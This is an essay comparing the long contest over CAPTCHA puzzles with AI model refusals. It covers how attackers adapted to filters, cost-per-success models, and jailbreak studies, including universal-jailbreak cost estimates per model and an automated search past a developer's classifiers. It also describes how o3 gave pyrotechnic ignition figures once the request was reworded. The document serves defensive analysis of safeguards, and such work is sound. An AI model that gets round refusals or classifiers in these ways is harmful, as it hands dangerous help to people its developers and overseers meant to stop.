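# Security arms races that defenders abandoned, and what they imply for AI model refusals

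## Filters, attackers who adapt, and what it means to give up a defence

In computer security, a filter checks what arrives at a service from outside, such as an email, a file or a sign-up form, and blocks what appears to be hostile. Attackers study the filter and change what they send, defenders repair it, and attackers change again. In several of these contests, the defenders eventually stopped depending on the filter and put their effort into watching how accounts behave over time, or into deciding who may have an account. Companies that build AI models now use filters to stop people from getting help with weapons or computer break-ins, and they have to decide whether the next repair is worth making.

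The most familiar filter of this kind is the CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that a website shows visitors before letting them open an account or post a comment. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defined it as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass but current computer programs can't. In one of the paper's examples, bots were signing up for thousands of free email accounts a minute, so Yahoo! asked each new user to type a distorted word, which software was then bad at reading. Programs can now read such words and solve many of the puzzles that replaced them. In *Robot Visions* (2026), free vision models running on ordinary computers got through 92.6% of 500 real sessions of reCAPTCHA, Google's version of the test.

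A refusal does a similar job inside an AI model, which is trained to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's model o3. When asked to explain how to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, with the electrical figures, o3 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." It supplied the same figures when the request was worded like a dry engineering exercise.

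Both checks judge a single attempt by its content, and neither stops someone whose attempt fails from trying again. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, calls such a check a single-interaction defence. The term also covers a classifier, a separate program that reads a request or an answer and decides whether to block it. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI changed its training so that the reward depends on the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the question, but this is still a judgement on one exchange at a time.

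### How attackers use a second try

An attacker who fails a CAPTCHA gets a new puzzle and can run the same program again, so even a solver that passes only 40% of the time has a 78% chance of getting through at least once in three tries. Repeating a refused request to an AI model word for word gains much less. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent each of four leading models 360 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks, repeating each request ten times. Grok 4.5, the most compliant model, gave a usable answer at least once to 15 of the requests, and none of the other three answered more than one.

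So the attacker has to change the request. Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what those safeguards should prevent. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. How many of these a tester finds depends on how "universal" is defined. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate, the share of target requests on which it works, reaches 75% in at least one field of misuse. (Other researchers use "attack success rate" for the share of attempts that succeed, which can be a very different number.) Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a stricter definition, under which a universal jailbreak is a simple recipe that turns any question into one the model answers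 as fully as it would without safeguards.

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack to suit it. Tests of defences often leave this attacker out. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that rewrites prompts before the model sees them, distinguishes attackers who don't know that a defence exists, those who know that there is one, and those who know the exact rule and can optimise against it. Its experiments replay a fixed set of attacks, so they test the defence only against the first group, and the paper doesn't claim that the defence is robust against the third. By contrast, Von Ahn and colleagues' definition allowed from the start for an attacker who knows everything about how a CAPTCHA works except the random draw behind each puzzle.

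A content check can fail even when the attacker does nothing clever. A dual-use request has the same wording whether its purpose is legitimate or harmful. The pyrotechnics question is nearly one of these, since a licensed display operator and a bomb-maker could both send it. Reading the text more carefully won't reveal the purpose, because the text doesn't contain it. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that minor paraphrases of dual-use requests changed how some models behaved.

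The alternatives use information from outside the single attempt. Batch-level monitoring, also AISI's term, means looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions or accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that asks Claude, the company's model, to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, which pointed to a rival laboratory copying the model's abilities. A risk score uses many signals to estimate how likely a visitor or user is to be abusive. Many websites that once relied on the puzzle now rely on a risk score. An access-based defence limits who may use a capability, for instance by checking identity or purpose.

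### Three meanings of "abandoned"

Abandoning a filter can mean removing it. If a website takes the puzzle off its sign-up page, everyone the puzzle used to stop can now get in, including people running the crudest scripts.

It can also mean that they kept the filter as a first layer. The puzzle stays because it takes few resources to run and blocks some of the traffic. Other checks handle whatever gets past it, and they would have more to handle if it failed completely.

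Giving up a filter can also mean no longer relying on it, whether or not it is still running. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misuse safeguards might soon become "load bearing", meaning that a developer's case for releasing a model would fail without them. A developer who assumes that determined people will get past every refusal, and therefore gives the model only to vetted users, no longer relies on refusals. Outsiders may not notice the change, because the model still refuses the same requests.

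Deciding to stop relying on a defence and deciding to remove it require different evidence. Proof that experts can break a model's refusals is a good reason to stop relying on refusals against experts, but a poor reason to remove them. The FAR.AI retry test shows that people who only ask, even repeatedly, get almost nothing from current models. If refusals were removed, all of those people would get the answers.

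### What a success costs the attacker

Suppose each attempt takes the attacker *c* in fees, computing or time, and succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, for an average total of *c*/*p*.

Researchers have estimated the cost of both kinds of attack this way. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven AI models on 18 types of CAPTCHA and multiplied the price of a call by the expected number of calls. On the types that models could mostly solve, each success with GPT-5 cost less than ten cents. On the six hardest types, it cost ten to a hundred times more. A jailbreak estimate must also include the cost of checking that a candidate works reliably. Timm and colleagues multiply the price per attempt by the number of candidates tried and the number of attempts spent on each. They assume the attacker tries each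 candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and runs the survivors on about a hundred. In July 2026 this came to about $58 for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and $278 for one of Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,200 in each field they tested. They left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's responses, so the figures don't cover a fully adaptive attacker.

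Now let each failure cost the attacker a further *b*, such as the value of a lost account. Of the 1/*p* attempts, one succeeds and the rest fail, which makes (1 − *p*)/*p* failures. A success then costs

*c*/*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Take an attempt that costs a tenth of a cent and works one time in a hundred.

| | *c* | *p* | *b* | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.001 | 1% | $0 | $0.10 |
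| Filter ten times harder to pass | $0.001 | 0.1% | $0 | $1.00 |
| $1 penalty per failure | $0.001 | 1% | $1 | $99.10 |
| Both changes | $0.001 | 0.1% | $1 | $1,000.00 |

Making a filter ten times better takes a lot of engineering, but it adds only 90 cents to this attacker's costs if failures carry no penalty. The penalty adds far more because the attacker fails 99 times for every success.

Defenders who impose penalties still need filters. With the penalty in place, the same tenfold improvement in the filter adds about $900 to the attacker's cost per success, instead of 90 cents. A penalty on failure also has little effect on an attacker who rarely fails. At the 92.6% pass rate in *Robot Visions*, a $1 penalty adds eight cents to the cost of a success.

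### Where the model can mislead

The formula assumes that the defender notices failures. If the defender notices only a fraction of them, the penalty shrinks in proportion. AISI's researchers used an automated search to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers. The search took about 660,000 queries and $330, or a twentieth of a cent per query, on accounts that were exempt from bans. If half of those queries had been flagged, and each flag had cost one cent, the search would have cost $3,300 more.

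It also assumes that the attacker can't change identity for free. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1998) analysed this problem for the early internet. When people can easily get a new name, they can misbehave without their reputation suffering. A ban costs the attacker no more than the price of a replacement account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives one part of that price, the cost of passing the text-message check that many sites require at sign-up. Over the year to July 2025, sellers charged an average of $0.26 to get a fake account through the check in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. If every failure meant a ban and a new account at the American price, the success in the example would cost $25.84, well below $99.10. If the ban came only after ten failures,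 it would cost about $2.67. These prices are only a rough guide for AI accounts, because they cover more than 500 websites and apps of all kinds. But large stocks of AI accounts do exist. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing them as the company banned them.

The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. Adaptive attackers learn from each failure, so *p* rises as they go and *c*/*p* overstates their costs. Wang and colleagues applied the simple formula only to solvers that don't learn, and separately tested solvers that remember earlier attempts. A universal jailbreak lowers the cost per request further, because the attacker pays for the search only once. Spread over a thousand later requests, $58 is about six cents each. Penalties also reduce the number of failures an attacker can learn from.

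Whether a price deters attackers also depends on what a success is worth to them. A price of $99.10 would ruin a spammer who sells accounts for cents, but it would hardly deter the person Clymer and colleagues have in mind, a novice with up to $30,000 who will spend weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Against such a person, *b* has to include things other than money. Under Clymer and colleagues' plan, staff report the worst cases to the authorities, and evaluators count bans in hours. Testers keep their accounts, but each time they would have lost one, the evaluators add to the testers' score the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks.

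### Four things to note in every case

The first consideration is the attacker's cost per success, because a defence that leaves it at a few cents does little to stop anyone who attacks in bulk.

Safeguards also burden legitimate users. Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that requiring two puzzles in a row cuts a program's success rate from 10% to 1%. A person who solves nine in ten would pass both only 81% of the time. Each legitimate user or request that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks is a false positive. Penalties make false positives more harmful, because an honest customer may lose years of work with an account that a reseller would replace in minutes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. The bans include those for breaching the terms of service and for use from unsupported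 countries, and many people never appeal, so the reversals are at best a lower bound on the number of mistakes. Friedman and Resnick noted that an entry fee lets a service trust newcomers but shuts out some who have little to gain from joining.

How long a repair lasts determines whether hardening a filter gives lasting protection or has to be repeated constantly. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. That is fast enough if attackers need weeks to find new ones, but far too slow if they need only an afternoon.

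The consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker depend on whether anyone can see it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so the attacker works on a private machine. The developer sees no failures and has no account to close, so *b* is zero.

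## CAPTCHA puzzles and the programs that learned to solve them

Von Ahn and colleagues presented the CAPTCHA as useful whether or not programs could pass it. If none could, websites could use the test to keep bots out, and if someone wrote a program that passed, that person had solved a problem on which AI researchers were stuck. In *Up to the Challenge*, a 2002 article in SIAM News, von Ahn invited people to break the puzzles "because we want people to do good AI".

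The 2003 paper calls a test an (*α*, *β*, *η*)-CAPTCHA if at least a share *α* of people pass it with a probability above *β*, and if any program that passes with a probability above *η* would provide a solution to a hard AI problem. "Hard" means only that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree a solution is hard to find. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of agreement when they assume that nobody can factor a very large number in a reasonable time. If that assumption starts to look weak, they can switch to a larger number, but AI problems can't be made harder in an equivalent way. The paper also acknowledges that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually.

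Von Ahn and colleagues replied that a CAPTCHA only has to work while a visitor is taking it. Unlike an old encrypted message, which next year's software may decrypt, an old sign-up check can't be passed later, and by then the website can have switched to another puzzle. They also argued that even a small gap between the pass rates of people and programs is enough, because a website can set several puzzles and a pass mark. The number of puzzles it needs grows roughly with 1/(*β* − *η*)², where *β* is the pass rate for people and *η* is the pass rate for programs. If the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 5, the website needs about a hundred times as many puzzles.

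AI research stood to gain from a break, but Yahoo! and other websites that relied on the test did not.

### Finding the letters and reading them

Course notes from Rutgers University trace the first distorted-text test to 1997, when the search engine AltaVista used one to stop spammers from submitting web addresses automatically. The test worked because text-reading software at the time was designed for clean scans of documents. The software had trouble with bent letters and background clutter, but people could still read the text because they fill in the missing parts of a shape without noticing.

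To read a distorted word, a program has to find where each letter begins and ends, which is called segmentation, and recognise the letters. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), Mori and Malik avoided much of this difficulty by using a dictionary, since Yahoo!'s puzzle, EZ-Gimpy, always showed one of 561 English words. Their program sampled points along the edges in the picture, recorded how the other edges lay around each point, and compared the results with stored records for the 26 letters. This gave it a list of places where a letter might be. It threw out every dictionary word whose three-letter sequences didn't all appear among these guesses, then compared the few remaining words with the picture in detail.

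This program named the right word in 158 of 191 puzzles, or 83%. Another version matched whole words instead of letters and reached 92%. Whole-word matching also solved a third of the puzzles in Gimpy, a harder relative of EZ-Gimpy in which the user must identify three of about seven words in a cluttered picture. The attack was the sort of AI research von Ahn had asked for. On their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik note that the same basic ideas had worked for finding people in photographs and recognising three-dimensional objects.

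In August 2004 Yahoo! introduced a CAPTCHA that used no dictionary words, mixed letters with digits, and ran lines and arcs across them. Two Microsoft researchers, Chellapilla and Simard, broke it the same year. In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, they attacked six CAPTCHAs in use on the web, which they called "human interaction proofs". For each one they wrote a short routine to find the characters, typically by converting the picture to black and white, erasing thin lines and keeping the large blobs. They then trained a neural network on 1,600 hand-labelled examples to read the character in each blob.

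| Puzzle | Letters found | Each letter read correctly | Average length | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo!, new version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo!, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.2 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

The last column is the chance of finding the letters multiplied by the chance of reading them all correctly. For Google's puzzle that is 0.102 × 0.893^6.5, or 4.9%. The network read Google's letters about as well as those in EZ-Gimpy, but the routine rarely found them because they were so close together that they often touched. Yahoo!'s new puzzle was slightly easier to break than its old one. Yahoo! had stopped using dictionary words, but this didn't hinder the attack, which had never relied on a dictionary.

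Even a 4.9% success rate was far too high by Chellapilla and Simard's standard. A failed attempt costs an attacker almost nothing, so they wanted a puzzle to stop all but one automated attempt in 10,000. They got this figure by dividing the cost of an automated attempt by the cost of a human solver. In the notation of the previous section, a puzzle is good enough once *c*/*p* exceeds the price of a human solver, because hiring one is then cheaper. EZ-Gimpy could never have met the 1-in-10,000 standard, because a bot guessing at random from the puzzle's word list would succeed about once in 600 tries.

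Segmentation is hard for a program because the program must search the whole picture, which contains far more shapes that aren't letters than shapes that are. If it finds 20 candidates and eight are real, a random choice of eight will be right once in 125,970 times. Chellapilla and Simard therefore added arcs that could be mistaken for parts of letters, and they found that people were surprisingly good at ignoring them. Microsoft used a similar puzzle for Hotmail sign-ups.

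### Distortion stops people first

Many designers instead made the letters harder to read. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) tested this approach in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* by showing increasingly distorted single characters to 44 employees of a large software company and to a neural network. Under mild rippling, the people and the network did equally well. As the rippling grew stronger, people's accuracy became poor, while the network still read more than 99.5% of the characters correctly, and more than 96% at the strongest setting.

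The network read the letters at least as well as people did under every kind of distortion that websites commonly used. So once a program has found the letters, more distortion locks out customers before it locks out bots. A companion paper, *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005), warned that puzzles were becoming harder for genuine users while attackers were getting better.

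Puzzles built around segmentation lasted longer, but attackers found ways to solve those too. *Video CAPTCHAs*, which proposed asking users to tag a video instead, cites reported break rates of up to 60% for Hotmail's puzzle and adds that many users found distorted text frustrating. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, tested 15 puzzles from popular websites, all with some protection against segmentation, and found 13 vulnerable. According to Laptop Mag's *Stanford Software Cracks Most Captchas*, the team's program solved 43% of eBay's puzzles, 42% of Reddit's and 25% of Wikipedia's, and the team counted anything above 1% as broken. The two puzzles it did not break were Google's own and reCAPTCHA, which Google had bought in 2009.

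Website operators could improve their own puzzles or give up designing them. In CRN's *CAPTCHA Security Weak On Popular Websites*, Bursztein said that many operators had designed their own characters without testing them properly. The study recommended varying the length and size of the text and closing the gaps between letters. The blog Darknet reported that the payment company Authorize.net and the news site Digg had switched to reCAPTCHA after the tests. Switching gave them a stronger puzzle, but one successful attack would now work on many more websites.

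The 2011 study's design guidelines lasted three years. Until 2014, attackers had to write a new segmentation routine by hand for each new puzzle, and no general method worked on letters that ran together. That year, *The End is Nigh*, by Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, described a program that found and read the letters in a single process. Chellapilla and Simard had sketched a similar idea ten years earlier, in which a program would run the letter-reader at every position in the picture and then choose the most probable combination of letters, but they had no results for it. After the 2014 paper, Bursztein and colleagues added a warning to their web page for the 2011 study that both the study's attacks and its design guidelines were obsolete. A website that followed the guidelines in 2011 had slowed attackers who wrote routines by hand, but it had no protection against a program that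 didn't need those routines.

### From text to pictures

According to the Rutgers notes, by 2014 Google's own machine learning systems could solve CAPTCHA and reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy, so distorted text no longer separated people from programs. Google then introduced an "I'm not a robot" checkbox and a risk score based on signals such as cookies and mouse movements, and showed a puzzle only to visitors whose score was inconclusive. The new puzzle was a grid of photographs in which the user had to pick out, say, every bridge or bus.

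ReCAPTCHA also shows how a puzzle can help the machines it is meant to stop. In its original form, each user typed one word with a known answer and another that scanning software had failed to read. When several people gave the same reading of the unknown word, the system accepted it. The answers helped Google digitise old newspapers and, later, read house numbers in its Street View photographs. The picture grids also supplied labels for Google's photographs. A program can learn from each correct answer, and reCAPTCHA collected them on a large scale.

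Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis were already using deep learning against picture grids in 2016, when they published *I am Robot*. In 2024 Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer at ETH Zürich solved reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles 100% of the time. They took YOLO, a free model that recognises objects in photographs, and trained it further for the task. According to the Rutgers notes, their program tried repeatedly, changed its apparent internet address and moved the mouse along smooth, humanlike curves. The 100% therefore measures how often the whole system, including the retries and the disguise, eventually got through, not how often it labelled a picture correctly.

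Like Mori and Malik, the Zürich group started from a general method for recognising objects. By 2024, though, attackers only had to take a model others had built and adapt it to the puzzle.

### AI agents take the test

Today's AI models need even less preparation. An agent is a model that can operate a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking, typing and dragging. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 types of modern puzzle, including sliders, jigsaws and dice to add up. It left out distorted text and simple picture labelling because basic software could already solve them. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40%. Each agent saw each type of puzzle only once, so the 40% figure is based on very few attempts.

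Within a year, models could solve some of the same puzzles. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every example of a puzzle that asks the user to select an animal. Leading models passed 80–90% of the time on Bingo, where the user swaps two squares in a grid to complete a line. Liu and colleagues followed an agent through a Bingo puzzle and saw it turn the picture into a list of rows, try swaps until one worked, and click twice. Puzzles like this suit models very well because they break down into small steps that are each easy to check.

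Models did much worse when the answer was an exact position or a count. Wang and colleagues, whose cost estimates appear in the previous section, also read through GPT-5's reasoning on the puzzles it failed. When it had to add up the dice in a picture, it explained the rules correctly and listed its subtotals, but arrived at 92 instead of 69. On another puzzle, it had to place a dot at the end of a car's route. It described how to trace the route but clicked more than 700 pixels from the end. The researchers then redesigned the animal puzzle to require precise clicking and counting, and leading models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero.

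Another of their results suggests caution about calling any puzzle hard. GPT-5 solved none of the puzzles that involve rotating an object to match a picture, but it solved half after the researchers put two worked examples in the prompt.

The largest of these tests, from mid-2026, was *HLL*, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", which ran eight agents on ten kinds of puzzle (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026). Four agents transcribed distorted text perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, solving 90% of the puzzles. Five of the ten kinds also had a harder version, with tighter tolerances or more confusing pictures. Claude's score on these five kinds fell from about 98% in the standard version to 62% in the harder one.

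Song and colleagues also checked how the agents reached their answers. For eight kinds of puzzle, they accepted a correct answer only if the agent's clicks and drags fitted the way the puzzle was meant to be solved. Claude's score on those eight fell from 88% to 24%, and the best score for any agent was 45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. This check lowered Claude's score far more than making the puzzles harder did. However, the test used the researchers' own rules, and the agents had no particular reason to imitate a person's movements. The Zürich group did have a reason to imitate human movements, and simulated them.

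Researchers now let programs pass a CAPTCHA far more often before they call it broken. Chellapilla and Simard wanted programs to pass less than 0.01% of the time, and the Stanford team behind the 2011 tests set the limit at 1%. Wang and colleagues set theirs at 40%. They class a puzzle that GPT-5 passes one time in ten as "hard", though it would have fallen far short of the earlier standards. The higher limit is partly justified because a call to a large AI model costs much more than running a small script. But the price of a given ability tends to fall, and a puzzle that is safe only because attempts are expensive will become less safe as it does.

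### Puzzles built around what people still do better

Liu and colleagues tried to restore the gap between people and programs with 27 new types of puzzle. Some ask the user to count holes, judge which shadow is plausible or recognise a shape that is visible only while it moves. Others require careful dragging. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles and took 31 seconds on average. The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. More thinking helped only a little. Gemini 3 Flash solved 0.6% at its lowest thinking setting and 3.2% at its highest.

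Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. They tested each candidate type on Gemini 3 Flash and kept it only if the model solved less than 30% of the examples and people solved more than 90%. This is a sensible way to build a CAPTCHA, but it selects for the weaknesses of one generation of models, so the results are weak evidence of how the next generation will do. Claude Opus 4.5 already solved 60% of one type, a jigsaw, though it saw only a few examples.

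Liu and colleagues argue that attacks on their puzzles would also be prohibitively expensive, and GPT-5.2 did cost $3,122 to test. But Gemini 3 Flash cost only $6.50 for all 519 puzzles, or about 40 cents per success. That is more than the half a cent to two cents that human solving services charge, according to Wang and colleagues, so an attacker would have little reason to automate. Still, someone who wanted a few hundred accounts could afford it. Time is a better obstacle, because the models that used the most reasoning needed between 16 and 77 minutes for a single complex puzzle. A website could set a time limit, provided that it left enough time for slower users.

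Other proposals also exploit human perception. In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) tested AI models on 500 strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits drawn as ASCII art, in which typed symbols form the outline of larger characters. None of the models read any string correctly, although Gemini 3 Flash got fairly close on some. IllusionCAPTCHA, a 2025 design described in the Rutgers notes, hides its content in optical illusions. AI models failed it completely, but 17% of people also failed on their first try, so a website using it would at first turn away about that share of genuine visitors.

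Chong is unsure whether the ASCII puzzles will last, because AI models can learn a task if people can label it on a large scale. With ASCII art, nobody has to do the labelling, since software generates each puzzle from a known answer. The free software library Chong used takes about a hundredth of a second per puzzle, so an attacker could produce a million labelled training examples on one computer in about three hours.

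Other CAPTCHAs have the same weakness, because a website needs an endless supply of new puzzles that a computer can grade. Von Ahn and colleagues made this a requirement and insisted that the program generating the puzzles be public. Mori and Malik were grateful for the public generator, which gave them a practically unlimited supply of test images. A company can keep its generator secret, but attackers can still collect puzzles from the website and label them by hand, as Chellapilla and Simard did with 2,500 examples of each type.

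### How long a human advantage lasts

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles for testing AI reasoning, show how quickly such a gap can close. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%, a slightly wider gap than Liu and colleagues found. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

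Either score would be high enough to defeat a CAPTCHA. The standard setup is fairer for comparing AI models, but the 100% matters more for a website because an attacker will use whatever setup works best.

The comparison isn't exact. ARC-AGI-3 is a well-known benchmark that AI companies want to do well on, while few of them care whether their models can count holes in a picture. An obscure puzzle might survive longer because nobody is working on it, but it would be risky to count on that. The models that Liu and colleagues tested date from late 2025, and any general improvement in following moving objects, remembering earlier steps or clicking accurately would help newer models with many of the 27 puzzles. AI companies are working on those skills because customers want agents that can fill in forms and use ordinary software.

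A CAPTCHA gets weaker even if no attacker studies it. Its security depends on people being better than machines at some task that takes a few seconds, and each general advance in AI leaves fewer such tasks. Requiring more puzzles can widen a small human advantage, as von Ahn and colleagues showed, but once machines are ahead, it widens their lead instead. A person who reads distorted text correctly nine times in ten will pass five puzzles in a row 59% of the time, while a program with the 99.8% accuracy that Google reached in 2014 will pass all five 99% of the time.

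## Paid CAPTCHA solvers and the move to risk scoring

People can solve CAPTCHAs by design, so an attacker who can't write a program to solve them can pay people instead. By 2010 this was an established trade. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied both sides of it in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). As customers, they sent puzzles from about 25 popular websites to eight solving services, one every five minutes for up to four months. They also signed up as workers on two sites that supplied labour to these services, to see whose puzzles came in and what the job paid. To avoid solving spammers' puzzles themselves, they sent each one back to the same service as paying customers and handed in the answer they received. They also interviewed the owner of one service, whom they call Mr. E.

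Seven of the services charged between $1 and $6.60 per thousand puzzles, and the eighth charged $20. The median answer took 14 seconds. All but one of the services got 86–89% of their answers right, though the researchers had to treat the most common answer as the correct one, and this method failed for about 8% of the puzzles they checked by hand. The largest service, Antigate, solved 27 to 41 puzzles a second without turning work away, so it must have had at least 400 people working at once.

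Advertised wages for CAPTCHA solvers fell from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to commonly $0.75 by 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. To find out where the workers were, the researchers sent them puzzles asking, in 14 languages, for the current time. Most workers retyped the question, but 78% of those who gave a time were in the time zone that includes China.

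### Why a harder puzzle doesn't help

Chellapilla and Simard wanted puzzles that cost more to solve with software than with human labor. Once software costs more, making the puzzles harder for machines achieves nothing, because attackers hire people instead. At $1 per thousand puzzles, human labor cost a tenth of a cent per puzzle.

A website could raise *h* by choosing a puzzle that takes people longer to solve, but this would also slow down its own visitors. In December 2009 Microsoft added a puzzle called Asirra to one of its websites, which asked users to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. Within six weeks a solving service called DeCaptcher was offering Asirra solutions at $4 per thousand, double its usual price. Its workers needed 39 seconds instead of 17 and got 46.5% right. The new puzzle cost attackers an extra fifth of a cent per solution. If it slowed genuine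 visitors by the same 22 seconds, a thousand visitors lost about six hours in total.

Cheap labour also made most solving software a bad investment. Mr. E had tried software too and called it "a big waste of time." Motoyama and colleagues imagine a program that costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of the puzzles it tries. If workers charge $0.50 per thousand puzzles solved, the program would have to solve 20 million, in more than 65 million attempts, to pay for itself. A well-run website would notice the change in its overall pass rate and switch to a new puzzle long before that. A program for solving reCAPTCHA became public in December 2009 and passed 18% of the time on the version then in use. By late January reCAPTCHA had changed its images, and nobody had updated the program.

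From this, Motoyama and colleagues concluded that careful defenders had largely won the contest against software. In most security contests, they argued, attackers produce new material, such as spam or malware, and defenders have the harder job of recognising it. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, which gave websites an advantage. That advantage never helped against paid workers, and against software it lasted only while each new puzzle required a new program. General methods for reading text had removed it by 2014.

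### A small charge on abuse

A CAPTCHA that anyone can get past for a tenth of a cent can't prevent abuse, but it can make abuse less profitable. Motoyama and colleagues consider a spammer who needs email accounts. An earlier study had estimated that a spam message advertising drugs earned about $0.00001, so at a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA, the spammer has to send 100 messages from a new account to break even. The researchers warn that these numbers are rough, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. An email provider can make the spam unprofitable by closing accounts before they send their hundredth message. If the price of solving a CAPTCHA halves, the provider has to close them before the fiftieth.

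Closing accounts and checking phone numbers cost the provider more than a CAPTCHA and bother customers more. Using a CAPTCHA lets the provider save these measures for suspicious cases. In 2010, Google was already asking for a text-message check after several sign-ups from one internet address. Gmail accounts had been selling for $8 per thousand on the underground market and became hard to buy at any price, although the evidence for this is anecdotal.

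The journalist Brian Krebs took a harsher view in Krebs on Security's *Virtual Sweatshops* (2012), calling CAPTCHAs ineffective against automated sign-ups and comment spam as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. Both judgements can be right, because the solving fee affects attackers very unequally. It may be enough to protect an obscure blog that no one would pay a tenth of a cent to spam, but it hardly matters to a large spammer. According to Mr. E, five to ten of his thousands of customers sent 75% of the traffic.

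*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven services that charge from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand puzzles, mostly below the $5 to $20 per thousand that Wang and colleagues reported. All seven got past the checkbox version of reCAPTCHA in 100 out of 100 tries. Some took less than ten seconds, which suggests that software now does much of the solving.

### From the puzzle to the score

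Google began to rely less on the puzzle in October 2013. *reCAPTCHA just got easier (but only if you're human)* (2013) explained that AI had "reduced the gap between human and machine capabilities in deciphering distorted text". The system now watched how visitors behaved before, during and after the puzzle, and gave easy strings of numbers to those who seemed human and much harder puzzles to those who didn't. Several readers asked in the comments why Google would show a puzzle if it already knew who was human. Part of the reason, according to the announcement, was that working on a puzzle gives Google more behaviour to judge.

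Since then, companies have moved further from the puzzle in several steps.

| System | Signals | Who sets the threshold | What happens to a doubtful visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA risk analysis (2013) | Behaviour around the puzzle | Google | Harder puzzle |
| reCAPTCHA version 2 checkbox (2014) | Behaviour, cookies, mouse movements | Google | Text or picture puzzle |
| reCAPTCHA version 3 (2018) | Behaviour across pages, state of the browser and account | The website, using Google's score | Whatever the website chooses |
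| Cloudflare Turnstile (2022) | Background checks on the browser | Cloudflare | A box to tick, or rejection |
| Google's QR-code challenge (2026) | Whether someone with a phone is present | The website, using Google's score | Must scan a code |
| Signed agent identity (2026) | Cryptographic signature from the agent's operator | The website | Judged on other signals |

In April 2014 Google announced that its software for reading house numbers could also read CAPTCHAs. Vinay Shet, reCAPTCHA's product manager, concluded that typing in the answer "should not be the only factor" in telling humans from machines, according to IBTimes' *New Google Street View Technology Can Decode CAPTCHA Security Tests*. Google introduced the reCAPTCHA checkbox that December, and *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) explained that distorted text, "on its own, is no longer a dependable test". The checkbox was also meant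 to be more convenient for users. In one week, more than 60% of reCAPTCHA traffic at WordPress and 80% at the online shop Humble Bundle got through without a puzzle.

In 2017 Google began letting most visitors skip the checkbox, The Next Web reported in *Google's security AI is now so smart it doesn't need to ask* (2017). reCAPTCHA version 3, released in October 2018, had no puzzles. Liu (2018) wrote in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* that version 2 had already moved puzzles "from a dominant to a secondary role" and that version 3 removed the need to interrupt people. Version 3 also left websites to decide how to handle suspicious visitors, a decision Google had mostly made for them before.

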